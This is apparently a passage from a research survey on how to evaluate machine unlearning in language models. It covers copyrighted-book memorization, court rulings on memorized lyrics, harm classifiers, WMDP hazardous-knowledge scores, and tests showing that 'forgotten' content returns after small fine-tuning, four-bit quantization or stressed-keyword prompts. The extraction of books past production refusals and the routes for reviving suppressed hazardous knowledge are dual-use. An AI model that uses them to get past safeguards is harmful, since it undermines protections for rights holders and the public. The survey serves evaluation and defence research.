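The newest figures come from *GROM* (2026), whose method updates the model in one step instead of through repeated training. Its PrivLeak score on News is −3.8, inside the range of −5 to 5 that Lee and colleagues accept, while NPO and gradient difference exceed 100. It also has the best overall score, 55.9 against 49.8 for SimNPO. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the membership test behind PrivLeak can vary a lot between random samples, so the gap between GROM's −3.8 and TPO's −6.1 may be due to chance. But a score of 109.6 means the test can pick out the forgotten articles almost perfectly, since the highest possible value with Lee and colleagues' reference model is about 113.

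### How much of a book is there to forget?

Before unlearning, the MUSE model could continue passages from the novels almost perfectly, because the researchers had just trained it on them. Ordinary models memorize far less of most books.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the model must give the tokens an average probability of about 87% each. Coverage is the share of the book that falls inside at least one passage whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

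The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books in training. All three models trained on a collection that contains both books.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | Coverage at 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
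| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

As with *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B memorized little of most of the 200 books. It memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the whole collection, but it memorized a few books almost completely, including *1984*. Given just the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, it produced nearly the entire text, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

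Cooper and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running the same measurement where memorization was impossible or unlikely. In books published after the Llama models were trained, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, but nothing unique to the book that quoted them. These controls serve much the same purpose as a retrained reference model, which nobody has for Llama.

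An unlearning check needs these measurements as a baseline. If someone tried to unlearn *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B and then found almost no copied text, the result wouldn't show whether the method worked, because the model reproduced almost none of the book beforehand. Coverage also depends on how much preceding text the model receives. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it was about 12.5% with 50 tokens and nearly 80% with 800. A check that used only short excerpts could therefore miss most of what the model had memorized.

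Commercial systems add refusals and filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these systems in August and September 2025, measuring how much of the first Harry Potter book each one wrote out in long, nearly verbatim stretches. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required adversarial prompts. Newer models have since replaced all four.

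The researchers warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because they used different settings for each. They chose mainly books that Llama had memorized heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the rest of the book could still be in its parameters.

### What courts have said about memorized text

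A German case concerned whether text that stays inside a model counts as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

The Munich Regional Court found two separate acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the chatbot's output (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it enough that the model could reproduce the lyrics recognizably, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data,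 but held that it does not cover memorization, because a lasting copy in the model serves no analytical purpose.

The evidence resembled a simple leakage test. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. OpenAI could not hold its users responsible because the prompts were simple, as Thyagarajan notes in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the ruling was under appeal.

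The same regional court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The case concerned six songs, which the court again found the model had memorized. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the work. The Freelance adds that this directly contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

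American courts have concentrated on training. Ahmed and colleagues summarize two US cases, against Anthropic and Meta, in which judges found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that the models could reproduce little of *Sandman Slim*, whose author is suing Meta. But they also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who is suing Meta too. They argue that such a model could legally be a derivative work of the books it has memorized, and that a court could then order its destruction, though US courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea.

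None of these rulings concerned a model that had undergone unlearning. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks song lyrics would not be enough, because the copy would still be inside the model. Updating the parameters might be enough. But the court inferred that the copy existed from the model's answers to simple prompts, so it is unclear whether the court would still find a copy in an updated model that reproduced the lyrics only after adversarial prompting or a little further training.

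## Do harmful terms and hazardous knowledge survive?

Unlike the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father or a page of Harry Potter, harmful content has no original for an evaluator to compare against, because the same dangerous advice can appear in countless wordings. There is usually no retrained reference model either, because nobody can list all the training texts the model learned that advice from.

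Harmless texts share much of the vocabulary of hazardous knowledge. For example, a toxicology textbook and a poisoner's notes share most of their technical terms. The worry is what a user could do with an answer, which depends on whether the answer is correct and complete and on what the user already knows.

Slurs are an exception, because the word itself causes much of the harm. Searching for listed terms can detect a slur about as well as a name, although it will also flag an answer that explains why the word is offensive.

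### Word lists, classifiers and judges

For most other harmful content, a word list can flag harmless text, such as advice on how to kill a frozen computer program, and miss harmful text, such as a politely worded threat. Researchers often take their forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with harmful and harmless answers. One of its questions is whether thin or fat people look better, and a reply can be cruel without using any word that would be on a list.

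A harm classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to sort texts into harmful and harmless. It considers the whole text but recognizes only the kinds of harm its examples cover. For example, a toxicity classifier trained on abusive comments detects insults and threats. Calm, accurate instructions for something dangerous contain neither, so the classifier may miss the answers that matter most.

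A language model judge can weigh context and purpose, but it makes the same kinds of errors here as on TOFU. It also needs to know the subject, because an invented laboratory procedure can look as alarming as a real one, and only someone who knows the field can tell it would fail. All these checks usually score one answer at a time, but a user could assemble a plan from several answers that each look harmless.

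### Two early experiments

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also trained the model to keep its original predictions on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. A second version added a "mismatch" loss, which trains the model to answer harmful questions with unrelated text. A classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF then judged the answers to 200 of the unlearned questions.

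In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024) applied the second version to two of the same models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, and judged the answers with a classifier trained on toxic comments. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group's classifier marked as harmful. The last column shows a control in which Yao and colleagues only trained the model further on ordinary books.

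| Model and study | Before | Gradient ascent | With mismatch | Books only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues | 47 | 1 | 6 | 34.5 |
| OPT-2.7B, Yao and colleagues | 52.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B, Yao and colleagues | 54 | 2 | 1 | 51 |
| OPT-1.3B, Arora and colleagues | 32 | | 8 | |
| OPT-2.7B, Arora and colleagues | 41 | | 11 | |

The rates of harmful answers fell sharply in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but most of the answers were blank or nonsensical. They intended this, since they had no examples of good answers to train on and argue that stopping harmful output matters more than producing something useful. A classifier counts a blank answer as harmless, so the rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether the model lost any knowledge.

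The control makes the figures even harder to interpret. Training OPT-2.7B on books did not target harmful answers, but it cut the model's harmful rate from 52.5% to 15%, almost three quarters of the reduction that gradient ascent achieved. The same training barely affected Llama 2. A harmful rate can evidently fall sharply just because training has changed how a model writes.

The two studies also report different harmful rates for the same models before any unlearning. OPT-1.3B's rate was 47% in one and 32% in the other, on questions from the same collection. The classifiers probably account for much of the gap, though the sampled questions and generation settings may have differed too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the classifier's accuracy. They proposed training the classifier on the material to be forgotten, but used one trained on general toxic comments.

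Yao and colleagues' classifier did learn from that material, so the check shares its labels with the training, and both miss any kind of harm that PKU-SafeRLHF lacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use a classifier to choose the harmful samples to unlearn. Reusing that classifier for the check would carry the same risk.

Yao and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers to harmful questions not used in the unlearning fell from about 52% to between 1% and 7%. They conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behavior. But when they apply the same method to false answers, they explain that the model only has to learn which kind of question not to answer, and that explanation fits the harmful questions equally well.

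In their experiment, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60 after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The model still gave harmful answers to harmful questions, and stopped only after about 1,000 batches. Training had made the recorded answers extremely improbable while leaving other harmful answers available. A term-level check based only on the probability of the recorded words would therefore have indicated success far too early.

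### WMDP: four options and a 25% baseline

The 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It is a proxy because the questions leave out the most sensitive information and cover related knowledge instead. This design assumes that a model without the related knowledge would also be less help to someone planning an attack.

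Each question has four options, labelled A to D. An evaluator usually takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that guesses at random gets 25% right. Researchers have no retrained reference model to compare against, so they use this chance score as the baseline and treat a score near it as a sign of removal.

A simple correction for guessing makes the scores easier to interpret. If a model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/4, so

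q = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 40% then means that the model knows about 20% of the answers, not 40%.

Chance accuracy is a convenient baseline but probably too low. A model that had never seen text about weapons could still rule out some options with school biology, and many cybersecurity questions require only ordinary software knowledge. Such a model might score 35%. Lowering its score to chance, 25%, would remove knowledge that nobody meant to target.

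A broken model also scores about 25%. If it answers A to every question, it is right whenever A is correct. Researchers therefore report a general test alongside WMDP, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU includes virology and computer security, so a small drop in the MMLU score may be a side effect of successful removal.

### Failing the format while keeping the knowledge

A model that does well on MMLU may still fail WMDP for reasons unrelated to forgetting, because training can affect its ability to choose a letter or to explain a procedure without affecting the other. Yao and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when their forget set and the ordinary training examples had different formats. The model could learn to decide what to output from the format alone, without unlearning the content.

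Other results differ on which test format exposes more. Eldan and Russinovich's model no longer produced the Harry Potter story when writing freely but could still answer multiple-choice questions about it. In Gupta and colleagues' 2026 tests on invented authors, multiple-choice questions exposed less than open ones. This supports the objection only weakly, because the judge scored how much of the reference answer appeared, and a single-letter reply contains none of it.

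When an answer to a WMDP question contains relevant knowledge but doesn't directly support the correct option, a score based only on the chosen letter counts it as showing no knowledge, although a user might find it helpful. The three-level judge that Reisizadeh and colleagues used in 2025 addresses this problem by placing such answers in a middle level.

Written answers are hard to grade because the reference answer is one short option, while a hazardous answer may run to several paragraphs and be right about some steps and wrong about others. Developers increasingly avoid this problem when testing hacking by giving the model a practical task and checking whether its solution works. In biology, the equivalent test would require laboratory work that nobody should carry out.

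### Does selecting tokens improve removal?

In May 2026, Wu and Zhou used WMDP to test whether unlearning works better when it targets selected tokens. WMDP's forget set consists of passages instead of questions, so they hid noun phrases inside the passages before scoring the tokens. One version of their method, hard selection, trains only on the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens. Another, soft weighting, trains on all tokens but weights high-scoring ones more heavily.

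The table shows some of their results for Qwen-3-8B, in percent. Lower is better for the first two columns of figures and higher is better for MMLU.

| Update | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| Gradient ascent, every token | 49.3 | 33.6 | 56.2 |
| Gradient ascent, selected tokens | 47.2 | 31.6 | 58.6 |
| NPO, every token | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO, selected tokens | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |
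| RMU, every token | 42.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 |
| RMU, selected tokens | 42.0 | 26.2 | 62.3 |

Hard selection produced a lower WMDP score than ordinary unlearning in all 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two subjects. The improvement ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points, averaged 2.0, and was about twice as large for cybersecurity as for biology. Soft weighting did slightly worse than ordinary unlearning in four of the 16 comparisons.

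These gains are small next to the effect of unlearning itself. NPO on every token lowered Qwen's biology score by 33 points, and selecting tokens lowered it by another 1.8. The choice of method also mattered more than the choice of tokens, since NPO on every token beat gradient ascent on selected ones. Selection helped more with preserving general knowledge, raising MMLU scores by an average of 2.6 points, so its main benefit seems to be limiting the damage from unlearning.

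Biology scores never came close to chance. The lowest was 32.8%, for Llama-2-7B with NPO and selected tokens. With the correction above, Qwen's best result corresponds to knowledge of about 21% of the biology answers, down from 68% before unlearning. The corresponding figure for cybersecurity is below 1%. Some of the remaining biology score may come from harmless general knowledge, but WMDP offers no way to measure how much.

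The results also do not show whether the method found the hazardous words. Zhou and colleagues had warned that hazardous knowledge is often spread over a whole passage. If so, almost any fifth of the tokens might work nearly as well, but the comparison did not include a run trained on a random fifth. As Wu and Zhou note, hard selection also changes the strength of the updates. This could explain part of the difference. They measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and did not test whether further training could recover it, which they name as a risk.

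### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous material before the model learns from it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot did this for part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The two stages were mid-training, which continues the original training on selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier does not suggest that Moonshot also filtered the data Kimi K3 originally learned from.

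Moonshot then tested two versions on an internal benchmark of exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released, filtered version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the filtered one gained 47.7, so about 83% of the improvement occurred without the security data.

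The scoring may understate the filter's effect. Maier notes that a model had three attempts at each task. Allowing several attempts tends to narrow the gap between two capable models. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the two scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. These figures are rough because tasks differ in difficulty.

Maier reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to the same two sources that it later filtered. If so, filtering should have removed more of that growth than it did. The model may be able to work out how to exploit a flaw from its general knowledge of programming, since exploiting a flaw and fixing it both require understanding what the program does and where it goes wrong. Or the filter may have missed much of the relevant material, as automatic annotators often do. The published scores are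 not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An outside test suggests that considerable ability remains. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI tested only the released version, so its results do not measure the filter's effect.

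### An ability without a list of terms

The filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to a retrained reference model, with the removed security data as the forget set. If Moonshot had trained on everything and then perfectly unlearned the security data, the result should, by the usual definition of unlearning, behave like the filtered model. It should therefore still be good at hacking and solve about 81% of the tasks.

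For a phone number or a page of a novel, removing the data also removes the risk, because a model trained without that text can hardly ever produce it. But an ability that rests on general knowledge can return without any of the forgotten texts. To remove it, a developer has to go further than matching the retrained reference model, which will probably make the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming.

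A term-level check would reveal little about such a model. It could show whether the model reproduces passages from the removed documents or remembers the names of particular tools. But a model that fails every question of this kind could still write a working exploit, because an exploit is code for one specific program and need not contain any listed term. A model could also define every term in a security glossary without being able to attack anything.

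For the same reason, Qwen's near-chance score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions does not show that unlearning works better than filtering. The questions test what a model can recall about security, while Moonshot's benchmark tests whether it can carry out an attack. To compare the two approaches, an evaluator would have to apply both to the same model and give both versions the same tasks.

A model that lacks a piece of hazardous knowledge may still be able to use it when a search tool or the user supplies the text. Tests without search tools or supplied text measure only what the model contributes from its parameters, but many people now use models that can search the web.

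## Is the content gone or only hidden, and can the tests tell?

A model that no longer names the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father after unlearning may have lost the fact or may only have stopped producing it. One way to check is to change something that carries no information about the father and see whether "civil engineer" comes back. Researchers have brought back content that had seemed gone by training updated models a little further on other material, storing their parameters less precisely, or stressing certain words in the question. But some tests also put content into the model, in which case its return doesn't show that it survived unlearning.

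### A little more training

In the experiment with Enron emails, brief fine-tuning on 50 samples brought back more than half of the personal details that gradient ascent had apparently removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues that used even fewer samples. They used RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology material, and the model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%. After training on just five samples from the retain set, it rose to 62.4%. Corrected for guessing, the three scores are about 53%, 7% and 50%.

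Five harmless texts can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of this knowledge must have been in the parameters all along.

Dorna and colleagues call further training benign if it leaves out the forgotten content. If the content returns after benign training, that suggests it was only hidden. Training on the forget set itself will teach any model the content again, so only an unusually fast return is suspicious.

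### Storing the weights at lower precision

Companies often shrink a finished model through quantization, which rounds its parameters, or weights, from 16 bits each to eight or four. Quantization adds nothing from the forget set. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had been updated on MUSE with six methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own and with two ways of protecting the retain set. The four methods with protection left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. For one version of gradient ascent on the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. Rounding to eight bits did not restore the text.

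The proposed explanation is that unlearning barely changes the weights. The software rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size set by the largest weight in its group. If the largest is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.31. At four bits, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. At eight bits, they become 0.319 and 0.313, so the change survives.

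*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.355 to 0.345 is rounded to 0.3 instead of 0.4. About one in ten weights that move by 0.01 will cross such a threshold, and the rounded value of each will change by 0.1, ten times as much. On average, the change should therefore survive even at four bits.

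They trace much of the problem to the unlearning software. It often stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.3 the gap is about 0.002, so a typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is lost to rounding, however often the software repeats it. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can change. Some four-bit formats then round these tiny weights to zero or the values next to zero, which wipes out most of the update. In the MUSE training code that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never changed.

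The remedy is to round each value up or down at random, with the closer option more likely, so that small steps add up. This change alone lowered the verbatim score on MUSE's news articles after four-bit rounding from 30.2 to 0.09. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the model with random rounding had already forgotten too much before the four-bit rounding. When Yuan and Yuan stopped the unlearning earlier, four-bit rounding raised the verbatim score by 24.9 points with the usual setting and by 2.1 points with random rounding.

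Five of the seven public code collections examined have the faulty setting by default on a single graphics processor. One of them, Dorna and colleagues' framework, switches to more precise storage when it runs on several processors, so the same method could pass or fail a four-bit check depending on the hardware. The result also depends on the four-bit format, since two common formats that round weights in groups of 128 restored almost nothing.

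Zhang, Wang and colleagues see a fundamental tension between keeping a model useful and preventing this kind of recovery. The later results suggest that much of the tension came from a setting that developers can correct, although the models with the corrected setting scored slightly lower on the retain set. *KUDA* (2026) describes another unlearning method whose effects survived both eight-bit and four-bit rounding on MUSE and WMDP, though the model lost some general usefulness at four bits.

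### Stressing the keywords

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models by changing the question without altering the weights. Their tool, UNPACT, measures how much less probable an answer becomes when one token of the question is removed. They called the tokens with the largest effect keywords, and compared them before and after unlearning across six methods, three models and three datasets. When unlearned models still answered news questions correctly, they relied on much the same keywords as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% when they answered wrongly.

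This suggested that unlearning had weakened the link between the question and the answer without removing the answer. The researchers therefore added an instruction that stressed the original keywords and had the model pick the most probable token at every step. The table shows the share of apparently forgotten answers that this recovered, averaged over the six methods, alongside the share recovered by sampling many answers to the plain question.

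| Dataset | Keywords stressed | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| News | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| Harry Potter | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| WMDP biology | 54.4% | 31.3% |

The stressed words come from the question itself, so they reveal almost nothing about the answer. However, the researchers tried several combinations of keywords for each question and apparently counted a single success as recovery. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in three attempts 58% of the time, so the WMDP result could be mostly luck. Luck is less likely to explain the results on the news questions, whose answers include details such as a pay rise of 6.5%. But some of the rates for individual methods may be based on very few questions. The highest rate for news was 83.3%, against 66.7% for sampling, and these figures match five and four successes out of six.

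Zhang, Qian and colleagues also tracked how often the models produced nonsense as unlearning continued. Unlearning with NPO and protection for the retain set was easy to reverse at first, but later broke the model. RMU seldom broke the model, but more training did little to make the content harder to recover. No method brought both nonsense output and recoverable content close to zero. The researchers blame the broken models on penalizing every token in the forget set, a problem that marking sensitive spans should solve.

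### Tests that supply the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many recovery tests cannot separate what a model kept from what the test added. They propose two principles:

- **Minimal information injection.** A test should add as little information as possible to the model, whether through training or through the prompt.
- **Downstream task awareness.** A test should reflect the different ways people will use the model, such as asking it to write an answer as well as to choose one.

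Their clearest evidence for the first principle comes from Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and tested it on other questions from the same collection. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. GPT-4 wrote the original answers, so the correct options may share patterns that a model can learn. If an updated model improves just as much after the same training, the improvement is not evidence that knowledge survived, and a test that treats it as evidence understates how well unlearning worked.

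Prompts can add information too. Some tests put an automatically optimized string of tokens before each question, and earlier work had used a 100-token string to raise an updated model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that naming the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could contain the answers. To test this, they trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the biology questions and optimized a string on it. When they gave that string to the original small Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

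This experiment is suggestive, but another explanation is possible. The capacity estimate is only an upper limit, and the researchers optimized the string on seven questions, which contain little information about the other answers. The original Llama may have contained more biology knowledge than its 39.9% score showed, and the string may have helped it output the right letters. A string optimized on a model that had not memorized the questions would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

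The evidence for the second principle is stronger. With an optimized string, an updated model scored 53.9% when the evaluator took its most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. An evaluator who ran only the written test would conclude that the knowledge was gone, but the letter test suggests that much of it survived. Further training also restored the original score when the evaluator used letters, but not when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. A test in a single format can therefore overstate or understate the success of unlearning.

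The answer format can even reverse the ranking of methods. One test looks for the shortest prompt that makes a model give the right answer. When the models answered by choosing a letter, both RMU and NPO seemed to have removed a little knowledge. When they wrote the answer out, the NPO model produced it more easily than the model with no unlearning. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test may add and reporting results for several formats side by side.

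### The same test on a model that never saw the content

The evaluator can address much of this objection by also running the whole test, including any extra training, on the retrained reference model as a control. Here is an invented example with 400 questions about the forget set.

| Model | Correct before further training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 5% | 40% |
| Retrained reference model | 5% | 30% |

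The updated model gained 35 percentage points, but the reference model, which had nothing to recover, gained 25. Only the remaining 10 points are evidence that content survived. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. With 100 questions, it would be about 13, so the difference could be due to chance.

The Enron experiment had such a control, which accounted for little of the recovery after gradient ascent but most of it after RMU.

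Both models need the same samples and the same number of training steps and attempts. If the test uses an optimized prompt, the evaluator should optimize it separately for each model, since a prompt that works on one may fail on the other. Even then the comparison can mislead, because a model damaged by unlearning may learn more slowly than a healthy one, which could hide content that survived.

If there is no retrained model to compare against, an evaluator can sometimes use a model released before the content appeared, such as Phi-1.5 for TOFU. The evaluator can also write a second set of questions about newly invented facts of the same kind. If further training improves answers to these questions as much as answers about the forget set, the model is probably learning a format or pattern from that training.

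*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to judge whether an updated model's answer most resembles the reference model's answer, the true answer or a deliberately wrong one. It scores the updated model separately on avoiding the true answer and on matching the reference, so a model that produces an arbitrary falsehood can do well on the first and badly on the second.

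### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on models whose training they controlled. Their first criterion is faithfulness: a metric should score models that have the knowledge higher than models that lack it. They used the same two groups of 30 small Llama models as in their test of ROUGE-L. One group had learned TOFU's facts in various forms, such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and the other had trained on similar material without those facts. They measured faithfulness as the metric's AUROC for separating the two groups, where 0.5 is chance.

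The second criterion is robustness. If a metric reports successful forgetting, that result should hold when someone disturbs the model. The researchers started with about 400 updated models. For each metric, they dropped the models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness and those that the metric itself did not rate as having forgotten. They then calculated two scores, each capped at 1:

- **Relearning** compares how quickly the metric rises when the updated model and the retrained reference both train on the forget set. If it rises by 0.2 for the reference and by 0.4 for the updated model, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.
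- **Lower precision** divides the metric's value before four-bit rounding by its value afterwards. A rise from 0.10 to 0.125 gives 0.8. (The paper seems to swap its labels for "before" and "after". Taken literally, its formula would reward a rise.)

The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. The table shows six of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Lower precision | Overall |
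|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength measures how much of the reference answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first seven of the nine words about Hsiao's father, the score is the fraction left to complete, 2/9 or 0.22. Exact memorization is essentially the memorization accuracy that Jang and colleagues used. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality depends, was the best at telling the two groups apart. But models that had forgotten the facts by this measure often relearned them much faster than the reference model did.

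These rankings come from one small model and one benchmark. The faithfulness test also covers only models that trained on all or none of the facts, whereas unlearning usually leaves a model somewhere in between. Robustness is harder to interpret, because a metric that barely responds to whether a model knows the facts will also barely change when the model relearns them. This may be why the probability of a paraphrased answer did best on relearning and worst on faithfulness. The harmonic mean only partly fixes this problem.

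The two winners also depend on the exact wording of the reference answer, so an evaluator would still need a judge to catch paraphrases.

### Forgetting beyond the tested items

A metric can be accurate about the forget set and still give no information about related material. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. A membership test suggested that the model had forgotten the fan fiction less thoroughly the further its sentences were from the novel's in the model's internal values.

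This first result is expected because the fan fiction was in the training data but not in the forget set, so a membership test should still detect it.

The main experiment avoids the problem by generating new sentences. Software looks for sentences that become more probable when the model trains on the forget set, but that produce internal values in the model far from those the forget set produces. Jia and colleagues did this for a novel, a set of toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. They applied two unlearning methods to three models for each of these datasets, which gave them 18 updated models. They then computed seven metrics for each updated model on both the forget set and the new sentences. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the average for the forget set differed from the average for the new sentences by more than half a standard deviation.

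The disagreement was much more common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons) than for the biology texts (22) or the toxic comments (17). The new sentences usually looked less forgotten than the originals, but they looked more forgotten in nine of the 77 disagreements.

The software deliberately searched for distant sentences, so the 61.1% is not a failure rate for ordinary text. In the tests on Llama, the gap generally narrowed when the researchers allowed closer sentences. The experiment also lacks a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Unlearning may have pushed the original sentences far below that model's level while returning the new sentences to about the right level. The gap would then mean that the method went too far on the original sentences, not that it stopped short on the new ones.

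Jia and colleagues accept that the unlearning methods may be partly at fault, but argue that a good metric should report the worst result across the forget set and related text. They apply this standard only to requests to remove knowledge rather than particular records. The standard makes most sense for hazardous knowledge, where a developer wants to remove an ability. Sentences that merely resemble the record matter much less to someone who wants a phone number deleted.

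### Claims of lasting removal

Singh and colleagues call forgetting with their method, JensUn, "almost irreversible". The loss that trains the model to reply "No idea" has an upper and a lower limit, so training can continue for a long time without ruining the model.

To test whether the forgetting lasts, they trained updated models for 600 steps on material unrelated to the forget set or the retain set. They then repeated their worst-case test on the 100 historical questions. In the table's last column, 0.5 means that, before this further training, the updated model's general responses were as good as the original's.

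| Method | Unlearning steps | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2 | 51 | 0.18 |
| Gradient difference | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 200 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 2,000 | 10 | 26 | 0.15 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 27 | 0.44 |
| JensUn | 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.39 |

After 200 steps of JensUn, the model answered none of the questions, but further training on unrelated material brought back 27% of the answers. That training could hardly have taught it about the Salem witch trials, so JensUn had only hidden those facts by making the model answer "No idea". After 2,000 steps of JensUn, only 8% came back, and the model was still fairly useful. Gradient difference also resisted recovery after 2,000 steps, but it had ruined the model.

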